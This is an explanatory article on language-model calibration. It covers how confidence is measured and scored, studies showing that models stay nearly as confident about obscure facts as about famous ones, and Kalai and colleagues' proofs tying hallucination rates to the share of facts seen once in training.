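# Can better training stop language models from sounding equally confident about well-known and obscure topics?

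## What it means for a model to be calibrated

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and many people use them to look up facts. These models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of someone less famous: Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each reply was just a date, as a correct reply about Einstein would have been, so a user had no way to tell that these were guesses.

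Researchers call such answers hallucinations, meaning plausible, specific and false statements that a model presents as fact. Each reply gave a false date and expressed no doubt about it. Calibration concerns the missing doubt. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. On obscure topics, which appear rarely in the training text, accuracy can fall while confidence stays high. The calibration gap is this difference in calibration between well-known and obscure topics.

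### From training text to an answer

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; it may break DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling explains how one model could give three different birthdays for the same person.

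The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, points out that no statement in this text is labeled true or false, and that the model gets only examples of fluent language to imitate. This produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything after that. It includes further training on example conversations, as well as reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that human raters or automatic checks prefer and so makes such answers more likely. Unwarranted confidence could enter at either stage, and much of the disagreement is about which one.

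### Four meanings of confidence

The most direct measure of confidence is token probability. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model assigned to that exact string. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) notes that this is the only confidence signal built into the model; researchers have to elicit or interpret the others. Token probability works well on a multiple-choice test, where one letter is the whole answer. It is harder to use with ordinary prose, because the model divides the probability of one answer among several strings, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

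Answer consistency avoids this problem by measuring how often a model gives the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled multiple responses to each question, used a second model to reduce each one to a short answer, and took the share of the most common answer as the confidence. If seven samples in ten are Paris, the confidence is 70%. But a model can also repeat the same mistake in every sample, so some researchers look for agreement between different models instead, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes.

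Stated confidence is the figure or phrase a model produces when the prompt asks how sure it is. It is easy to collect but, in small models at least, not very informative. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) collected 15,000 stated percentages from five small Qwen2.5 models, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. It also let the models pass on a question, with one point for a right answer, two points off for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two-thirds, so a model that is really 90% sure should never pass. Yet where the stated figure was 90 or more, the models passed 26.8% of the time. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes other small post-trained models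 that also report near-maximum confidence whether they are right or wrong.

Most users never ask a model for a percentage and instead judge its confidence by its tone. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes one scheme that divides cues about confidence into explicit markers, such as "I'm not sure", and implicit ones, such as supplying details or backstory. Implicit markers are easy to overlook. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and added Harvard University and the year 2005, but the title and year were wrong. The answer contains no explicit claim of certainty, but its details have much the same effect on a reader.

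These measures can give different results for a single question. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Its token probabilities are then low, as they should be, and repeated sampling produces many different dates. But each reply still states one date without hedging, and the user sees only one reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore want every evaluation to specify which signal it tests.

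Published comparisons have not settled which signal is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated confidence beat sampled probabilities, another in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and a third in which answer consistency beat stated confidence. Its own experiments show that which signal is best calibrated can change with the measuring procedure, even when the answers are identical.

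### How researchers measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, for every p between 0 and 1:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

The same test applies to weather forecasters. It should rain on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. Kalai and colleagues use a weaker condition, which compares probabilities at only one threshold, to prove that base models make errors.

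No finite test can check every value of p. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated model lies along the diagonal. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers n_b in each bin b out of N in total:

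ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A perfect score is zero, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model can approach zero by giving its overall average accuracy as its confidence on every question.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

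The Brier score is the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. This property makes proper scoring rules candidates for training rewards.

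Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order matters, so raising every score by the same amount doesn't change AUROC. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE because confidence can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate successes from failures.

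### An example with 200 questions

A model answers 100 questions about well-known subjects and gets 90 right. It then answers 100 about obscure subjects and gets 30 right. It states 60% confidence in every answer. Because 120 of the 200 answers (60%) are right, the model is perfectly calibrated across all 200 questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it is 30 points underconfident on the well-known subjects and 30 points overconfident on the obscure ones, so someone who asks only about obscure subjects sees only the overconfidence.

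The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this problem. Each right answer scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each wrong one scores 0.6² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. If the model had given the same answers but stated 90% confidence on the well-known questions and 30% on the obscure ones, the average would have been 0.15. The table also includes a model that states 90% throughout, which is closer to how the small Qwen models behaved.

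| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% on everything | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 90% on well-known, 30% on obscure | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

*Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) splits the Brier score into three parts, which shows where the extra 0.09 comes from. Calibration loss comes from a mismatch between confidence and average accuracy. Grouping loss arises when questions with different chances of a right answer receive the same confidence. Irreducible loss remains even when the confidence on every question equals the true probability. For the model that states 60% throughout, calibration loss is 0, grouping loss is 0.09 and irreducible loss is 0.15. All of its avoidable loss is therefore grouping loss, which ECE does not detect.

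The same thing happens with real models. Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and used the consistency of its answers as the confidence score. Over the whole set, confidence was close to accuracy. The match was worse for less popular people and very bad for almost all the Indian and Chinese people in the set.

Ghosh and colleagues found a related problem when they compared signals on 842 questions. After they converted the models' verbal labels into calibrated probabilities, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for answer consistency. Its ECE was lower largely because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%. Answer consistency had about twice the resolution, a measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

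The zero for the 60% model also depends on the mix of questions. With 50 well-known questions and 150 obscure ones, accuracy drops to 45% and the model is 15 points overconfident overall. A single calibration figure therefore means little without a description of the test that produced it.

A score of 0.15 is the best possible only if all questions within a group have the same chance of being answered correctly. A model that could pick out some of its 30 correct obscure answers, and state higher confidence in those, would score better. Closing the calibration gap between the two groups requires only lower stated confidence on obscure questions as a class.

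Developers could report these measures on most existing benchmarks, but few appear to. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They offer this as an illustration, not a complete survey.

### Unavoidable error and unavoidable overconfidence

Even if no amount of training can remove a model's errors on obscure topics, training could still stop the model from sounding as sure about those topics as it does about famous ones. Arguments about hallucination often treat these as one question. The model that states 90% and 30% shows why they are separate. It still gets 70 of the 100 obscure questions wrong, as someone who thinks the errors are permanent would expect, but it states only 30% confidence when it answers them.

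The word "hallucination" makes the two claims easy to confuse. OpenAI's summary first describes hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", then later as "plausible but false statements", with no mention of confidence. A wrong answer given with 30% confidence fits the second description better than the first. OpenAI does still distinguish the two claims. It says accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable, but hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can decline to answer.

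Kalai and colleagues name Jones (2025), Leffer (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2024) among the many who have argued that hallucination is inevitable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of their paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) accept much of this claim as it applies to error, writing that facts without repeated support in the training data "yield unavoidable errors" in pretraining. They reject it as it applies to confidence, arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models and survive post-training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

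## How confidence and accuracy differ between well-known and obscure topics

In most studies, models' confidence falls on obscure topics, but by much less than their accuracy, and in a few studies it barely changes. The size of this calibration gap depends on what researchers count as obscure, which confidence signal they record, and whether the obscure questions are also harder in other ways.

### Popularity and nationality

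The birth-date test on Mistral-7B was part of a larger 2024 study by Chen and colleagues. In that test, the model's confidence looked right on average but was wrong for almost all the Indian and Chinese people. The researchers wrote roughly 10,000 questions on each of three topics, which were people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs. They took the correct answers from YAGO, a public database of facts, and measured a subject's popularity by the number of other Wikipedia pages that link to it.

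In the birth-date test, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people. The researchers also compared answers with similar confidence scores. Among these, answers about popular subjects tended to be right more often than average, and answers about obscure subjects less often, so the scores did not fully reflect how obscurity affected accuracy. Nationality is a rougher guide, but it can overlap with obscurity to a model, because a person famous across India may still appear rarely in the model's training text.

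The good average result also depended on using answer consistency as the signal. When Chen and colleagues instead asked Mistral-7B to state a probability, its calibration loss on birth dates was about 100 times as large.

The usual fix for poor calibration replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed at that score. For Mistral-7B's answers about composers, this cut calibration loss from 3.84 to 0.18 (in the paper's units), but grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14. Correcting the scores separately for clusters of similar questions reduced the measured grouping loss to zero. Correcting only the average can therefore leave the calibration gap in place.

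### Films, songs and basketball players

The entity in a question, the entity in its answer, and the relation between them can differ in popularity. If the question is "Who directed this film?", the film may be obscure while its director is famous, or both may be famous although few texts mention them together. *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) measures an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and a relation's popularity by the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both entities.

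They asked two small open models and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The films were the most popular subjects and the players the least. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The table gives average confidence first and accuracy second, both in percent.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
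|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99 / 95 | 95 / 73 | 79 / 35 |
| Llama3-8B | 91 / 73 | 80 / 39 | 60 / 13 |
| Qwen2-7B | 82 / 43 | 78 / 26 | 75 / 10 |

ChatGPT was 20 points less confident about the players than about the films, but its accuracy was 60 points lower. Its overconfidence was 4 points for the films and 44 for the players. Llama3's confidence fell by about half as much as its accuracy. Qwen2's confidence fell the least, by 8 points, while its accuracy fell by 33.

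These comparisons mix obscurity with the type of question, since a birthplace may be harder to learn than a director for reasons unrelated to fame. Within each set, however, every question asks for the same kind of fact, and ChatGPT's accuracy still rose faster than its confidence as the entity in the question became more popular, so its overconfidence shrank. Relation popularity usually had the strongest link with accuracy, though the correlations ranged only from 0.13 to 0.54, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. One exception to the pattern was Llama3 on basketball players, where its confidence was no closer to correctness for more popular players.

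In seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, the popularity of the entity in the question correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy. Ni and colleagues suggest that a familiar name may raise a model's confidence even when the model does not know the answer. If so, a model could be particularly likely to give a confident wrong answer when asked for an obscure fact about a famous subject.

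When the models were wrong, they often named something more popular than the correct answer, such as a well-known city as an obscure player's birthplace. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. Average confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however popular the chosen option was, even though accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular choices to 3% for the most popular. Accuracy was probably that low because the questions had famous names among the wrong options, so the result is weak evidence about everyday use.

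Ni and colleagues then used popularity to correct the confidence scores. Token probability alone predicted whether an answer was right 78.4% of the time, averaged over all models and sets. Adding the popularity of the question's entity, of the model's answer and of the relation between them raised this to 83.7%, which shows that token probability had left out useful information about obscurity. Using the models' own estimates of popularity raised it only to 80.3%.

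Models are not always less accurate about obscure topics, and when accuracy is similar, sounding equally confident is not a fault. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured an entity's popularity by the number of statements about it in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes, and sampled 200 entities from each of three popularity levels. The share of DeepSeek V3.2's statements that were correct rose from 37% for the least popular entities to 48% for the most popular, while Llama 4 Scout's fell from 46% to 43%. However, Llama 4 Scout produced only about 9% of the known facts at every level, so it may have said little about any of the entities.

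### When stated confidence does not fall

Users don't see the probabilities of individual tokens, but they can ask a model how confident it is. The figure it states can respond even less to obscurity than those probabilities do. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested models on recommending items from a catalogue and counted any recommended item not in the catalogue as a hallucination. It divided users into four groups by the popularity of the item the model was meant to find. On Amazon products, the share of Mistral's recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 52.1% for the group with the most popular items to 28.2% for the group with the least popular. For Claude, it fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average stated confidence was essentially the same across the four groups.

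This is literally equal confidence, and it made the scores almost useless for filtering out hallucinations. Across the study's 48 combinations of data, model and threshold, discarding the least confident recommendations reduced the hallucination rate by a median of 0.02 percentage points, and in 18 combinations the rate went up. But the task is unusual, because a model may know plenty about a product without knowing whether a particular catalogue lists it.

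Models, including newer ones, are also less well calibrated on ordinary factual questions about rare subjects. *I-CALM* (2026) ranked facts by popularity and compared GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini on the top and bottom thirds. Under every reward scheme tested, both models gave fewer false answers about the more popular facts and had lower expected calibration error (ECE) and Brier scores on them.

The choice of confidence signal can matter as much as the choice of model. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared signals on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure entities. For ordinary instruction-following models, the average ECE was 0.59 with stated confidence and 0.41 with the answer's token probabilities. For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, the figures were 0.71 and 0.30. These averages cover the whole question set, so they do not measure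 the calibration gap between popular and obscure entities.

### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Obscure topics are hard to test because researchers need a reliable answer for each one, and few sources may exist. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) avoids this problem by asking models about invented concepts. Any specific information a model gives about them is false, so the researchers need no answer key.

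They recombined parts of real names. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and fragments of historical names produced "Battle for Wagner". They then searched for each result in Dolma, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discarded any that appeared there, which left 62,411 concepts. They asked models whether each concept existed, what it meant, and what date and place were associated with it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained, and every reply that did not abstain counted as a hallucination.

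The six open models given the full test hallucinated, on average, in 16.2% of replies when asked whether the concept existed and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Across all questions, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. But Llama 3.1 8B also abstained relatively often on real concepts, so its low rate came partly from a general tendency not to answer.

Jung and Gonen tested whether invented concepts can stand in for rare ones by comparing both with common ones. Rare concepts appeared no more than 15 times in the Dolma corpus, and common ones at least 500 times. Eight models answered four types of question about two sets of concepts, giving 64 abstention rates each for invented, rare and common concepts. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with those for common ones. The two correlations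 should have been similar if the models had differed only in their overall tendency to abstain. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, whereas on common ones they more often declined to give a detail while treating the concept as real.

Invented concepts are therefore a reasonable stand-in for rare ones when studying when models abstain, but they can mislead. The abstention rates for the two can be strongly correlated without being equal. A model could abstain on 80% of invented concepts and 40% of rare ones and still fit the correlation. Abstaining is also always right for an invented concept, but a model may know the answer about a real one, and abstaining would then withhold useful information.

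The wording of the questions also affects how often models hallucinate. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on 2.8% of invented terms when asked whether they existed, but on 35.0% when asked what they meant. Asking what a term means presumes that it exists, so some of these hallucinations may come from accepting that premise rather than from failing to recognise that the term is unfamiliar. Two human raters also found the invented entities as plausible as rare real ones but less specific. A name missing from Dolma, which ends in 2023, may still belong to something real.

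PhantomBench measures how often a model answers, but not how sure the model claims to be when it does. Abstaining replies can also contain errors. Jung and Gonen examined 64 of them by hand and found false information about related concepts in 11.

### Obscurity and difficulty

Models are also overconfident on hard questions that don't involve obscure topics. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, ranging from general knowledge to logic puzzles for law-school admission. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles and mostly underconfident on two easier sets, one on science and one on reading comprehension.

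The study created LifeEval as a cleaner test of difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probability from US government life tables. The subject stays the same across questions and only the difficulty changes. That difficulty is apparent from the question, since a one-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year one.

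On the hardest version, with a one-year margin, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%, so they were about 25 points overconfident. On the easiest, with a 20-year margin, their stated confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%, so they were about 12 points underconfident. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does.

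Individual models varied widely around the average. The study measured how quickly overconfidence grew as the best achievable chance of success fell. A value near 1 means confidence hardly responded to difficulty, and a value near 0 means it responded about as much as it should. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence was nearly the same regardless of difficulty, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The average was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

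*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar increase on other tasks. All 12 models it tested were more overconfident on hard tasks than on standard ones. The GPT model's overconfidence rose from 11 points to 37, and Claude went from 3 points underconfident to 20 points overconfident.

The calibration gap could therefore be partly a case of the hard-easy effect. Models make more errors on obscure subjects, and their confidence may respond too weakly to an increase in errors, whatever the cause. But obscure questions are hard because they depend on knowing a particular fact. A basketball player's birthplace is easy for anyone who has read it and close to a guess for anyone who hasn't. LifeEval's questions are hard for a different reason, since even a model with the complete life tables could not predict the year a particular person will die.

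Changing a question's difficulty while keeping the facts the same can separate the effect of difficulty from that of obscurity. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) had six models answer questions first without help and then with four options to choose from. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them about little-known details. When asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010, one model answered Geoffrey Hinton, a famous AI researcher, with 93% confidence, but the winner was Michio Sugeno.

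Without answer options, GPT-4o got 35% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45. With options, it got 73% right and its ECE was 0.037. The facts were equally obscure in both cases, so obscurity alone cannot explain GPT-4o's overconfidence. Llama 3 8B improved by about as much, from 5% right to 44%, and its ECE fell from 0.81 to 0.36, but it remained far worse calibrated than GPT-4o. Choosing an answer is also a different task from recalling one, because an option can help the model recall the answer or rule out a bad guess.

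Difficulty does not explain everything either. In a later version of the study, with nine models and three sets of questions, Chhikara reports that large models are sometimes worse calibrated on easier questions. Chen and colleagues also compared answers with similar confidence scores and found that popularity predicted errors the scores missed. Neither experiment varied obscurity while keeping accuracy fixed, which would directly test whether obscurity has an effect of its own.

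### Law, medicine and science

Case law allows a comparison between well-known and obscure topics because lawyers cite some cases constantly and most hardly ever. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes tests in which models hallucinated less about more prominent cases and did poorly on the local knowledge of lower courts. In a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues, summarised in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), hallucination rates on questions about US federal cases ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Those models are now old, and the figures measure errors, not confidence.

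Newer legal studies measure confidence, but not how it varies with a topic's obscurity. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, 1,000 questions about legal holdings, the points of law that courts decide. When none of the options was correct and the model was free to abstain, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. The confidence scores were still of some use, since ignoring answers given with less than 90% confidence removed many of the wrong choices. However, finding the right cutoff requires questions with known answers.

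*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on legal cases and found lower accuracy on those that depended on modern statutes. Average self-rated confidence on these cases still ranged from 8.8 out of 10 (Perplexity AI) to 9.4 (ChatGPT running GPT-5.2). In one case, Meta AI rated its confidence 10 out of 10 after missing that the court had recalled an earlier ruling. The study describes its results as evidence of high-confidence errors, not as a formal measurement of calibration. Obscurity may not explain these errors, since recent law may also be difficult because it has changed.

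Extra training on medical text had mixed effects on how models handled PhantomBench's invented medical terms, such as "hemophilia lymphoma". Averaged over the four types of question, MedGemma 4B hallucinated 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. But BioMistral 7B hallucinated more often than its general counterpart, at 76% against 67%. A legal model, SaulLM 7B, also did worse than its general counterpart on invented legal terms, at 90% against 64%. Specialist training can evidently make a model more likely to answer without making it better at recognising terms it has never encountered.

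The largest body of data on confidence comes from scientific question answering, but the questions again vary more in difficulty than in obscurity. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models, on questions ranging from simple recall to expert problems in physics, chemistry and biology. When asked for their confidence, most models gave one of a few high figures, and among instruction-tuned models those figures showed no correlation with accuracy. The gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. Answer consistency was well calibrated on the same responses, so the models' repeated answers showed uncertainty that their stated confidence did not.

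Little-studied species offer a more direct test of obscurity. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) found models 6.5 percentage points more accurate on vertebrates than on other groups, and much weaker on fungi, which scientists have studied far less. The study did not measure confidence. For bacteria, *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, from the German infection-research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test in which models rate their knowledge of a species as limited, intermediate or extensive. The researchers compare these ratings with how much information about the species is on the web.

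According to Helmholtz HZI's *Web Alignment Gap Analysis*, the best models' ratings of their own knowledge of a species closely follow the species' web presence. Models whose ratings follow it poorly tend to be overconfident about obscure species or needlessly unsure about well-documented ones. Some models can therefore state lower confidence for obscure subjects, at least when they rate their overall knowledge of a species. The test does not show whether a model that rates its knowledge of a species as limited would also hedge when asked for a particular fact about it.

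## The case that errors on rare facts follow from learning to predict text

Models make more errors on obscure subjects but usually express only a little more doubt about them. One explanation is that both facts result from pretraining, in which a model learns only to predict text. On this account, a model that predicts text well will produce false details about rarely mentioned subjects and will state them the same way it states true ones.

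### Why a guess reads like a fact

A model learns the form of a sentence from a huge number of examples. It can learn that a date follows "was born on" from biographies, obituaries and encyclopedia entries about anyone. But it can learn one person's birthday only from texts that state it, and most people's birthdays appear in few texts or none.

In their summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues compare this with sorting photographs of pets. Given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm learns to tell the animals apart because they look different. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, even the best algorithm would keep making errors, because nothing in a photo indicates the date. Like the difference between cats and dogs, spelling follows patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow, but errors about arbitrary, rarely mentioned facts remain.

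When a base model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, each gets about 0.27%. Sampling still picks one, say 21 August, and the resulting sentence gives that date without qualification. For Einstein, almost all the probability goes to 14 March, but the sentence has the same form, so readers cannot see the difference in probability. Always choosing the most probable date would not help, because the output would still be a single date even if its probability were only 1%.

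A person who doesn't know a stranger's birthday will usually say so, but a base model rarely will, because such admissions are rare in the text it imitates. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely if the training data has no such retractions. People generally write down a stranger's birthday only when they have a source for it, and otherwise leave it out. Stating a date without hedging is therefore a good imitation of how people write about obscure subjects, even when the date is false.

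Good prediction and truthful writing can conflict even when every training text is true. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. Word probabilities are useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences of this kind will produce mostly false ones.

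### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala formalized this argument as a theorem in a 2024 conference paper. They assumed conditions more favorable than real ones, in which the training text contains no errors, the world does not change, and the model writes without a prompt. They also assumed that each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind and that these facts are arbitrary, meaning that nobody could work out an unseen one from the others. For example, what someone had for lunch is usually arbitrary, but the fact that 572 is less than 120,523 follows from a rule.

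The proof starts by estimating how much the training text leaves out. Suppose it contains 100 mentions of birthdays, covering 20 people who appear once and 8 people who appear ten times each. If we remove one mention, the other 99 will include the same person unless that person appears only once, which is the case for 20 of the 100 mentions. About 20% of future mentions should therefore concern someone who isn't in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

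The 20% figure is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and Vempala call it the monofact rate. It is a share of mentions. The share of people who appear only once is higher in this example, at 71% (20 of 28).

The proof then relies on generative calibration, which means that the statements a model generates with a given probability appear in natural text, on average, with the same probability. This is different from the model's confidence matching its accuracy. If 20% of statements in natural text concern facts missing from the training data, a model with generative calibration must also generate statements absent from that data at least about 20% of the time. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, which vastly outnumber them, so nearly all the unseen statements the model generates are false.

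In the simplest version of the result, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets, where n is the number of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small if the training set is large and there are far more plausible falsehoods than facts. That leaves the singleton rate and the miscalibration, which here means the mismatch between the model's probabilities and natural text.

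More data need not reduce the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in collections that follow a power law, the fraction of entities that appear exactly once often stays constant as the collection grows. Adding web pages gives some facts a second mention, but it also introduces new facts, such as minor details in public meeting notes. Developers also remove duplicate documents before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

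### From writing text to judging it

In their 2026 journal paper, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover prompts, such as users' questions, and abstention, where a model declines to answer. They did so by showing that, for a model with generative calibration, writing valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a given text is valid.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but wrong ones. In the judging task, half of the examples come from natural text, all of it valid, and half come at random from E. A classifier must label each example as valid or wrong. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It labels a text valid if the probability it gives that text exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 relates the classifier's misclassification rate to the share of errors in what the model writes:

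error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

For a birthday missing from the training data, the classifier can do no better than chance, so it mislabels half of those examples. If 20% of the questions concern such birthdays and the classifier makes no mistakes on the rest, its misclassification rate is 10%. Doubling this gives the model's error rate when it generates text, which is 20% before the corrections.

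The factor of 2 comes from counting mistakes on each side of the threshold. Suppose the model gives a wrong text a probability above 1/|E|. The judging task draws that text with probability 1/(2|E|), so the text adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects because the model gives them too little probability. If 20% of natural text lies there and δ is small, about 20% of what the model writes must lie there too. Valid texts below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of that 20% must be errors.

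The term δ is a weak measure of generative calibration. It is the difference between the share of natural text to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E| and the corresponding share of text the model generates. If the shares are 80% and 75%, δ is 5 percentage points. Anyone with samples of both kinds of text can estimate it.

Pretraining should make δ small. If the model generates texts above the threshold more often than they occur naturally, scaling down all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so the training loss is not yet at a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss with respect to this scaling, and the slope is zero at a minimum. A small δ is also easy to achieve, since a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero despite having learned nothing.

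### Birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%

Theorem 3 applies this result to arbitrary facts. Each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and "I don't know" always counts as valid. For N training examples and a singleton rate sr, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which for birthdays is 364. The key step in the proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, concerns the birthdays missing from the training data. The data contains no information about them, so the model would be the same whatever they were. One can therefore imagine choosing those birthdays after the model is trained, which shows that no training method could have prepared the model for them.

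In their main text, Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. The full formula gives a slightly lower minimum, or a much lower one if the training set is small. One term, 2/364, subtracts only about half a percentage point. Another depends on N, the number of training examples of this kind of fact, and subtracts 33 points for 100,000 examples, 11.8 for a million and 1.5 for 100 million. Even an enormous body of text may contain too few such examples for a strong guarantee.

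The supplement also proves a limit in the other direction. It describes a simple training method that achieves a δ of zero and keeps the error rate close to the singleton rate. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

| Birthday examples | Errors are at least | Simple method's errors are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
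| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

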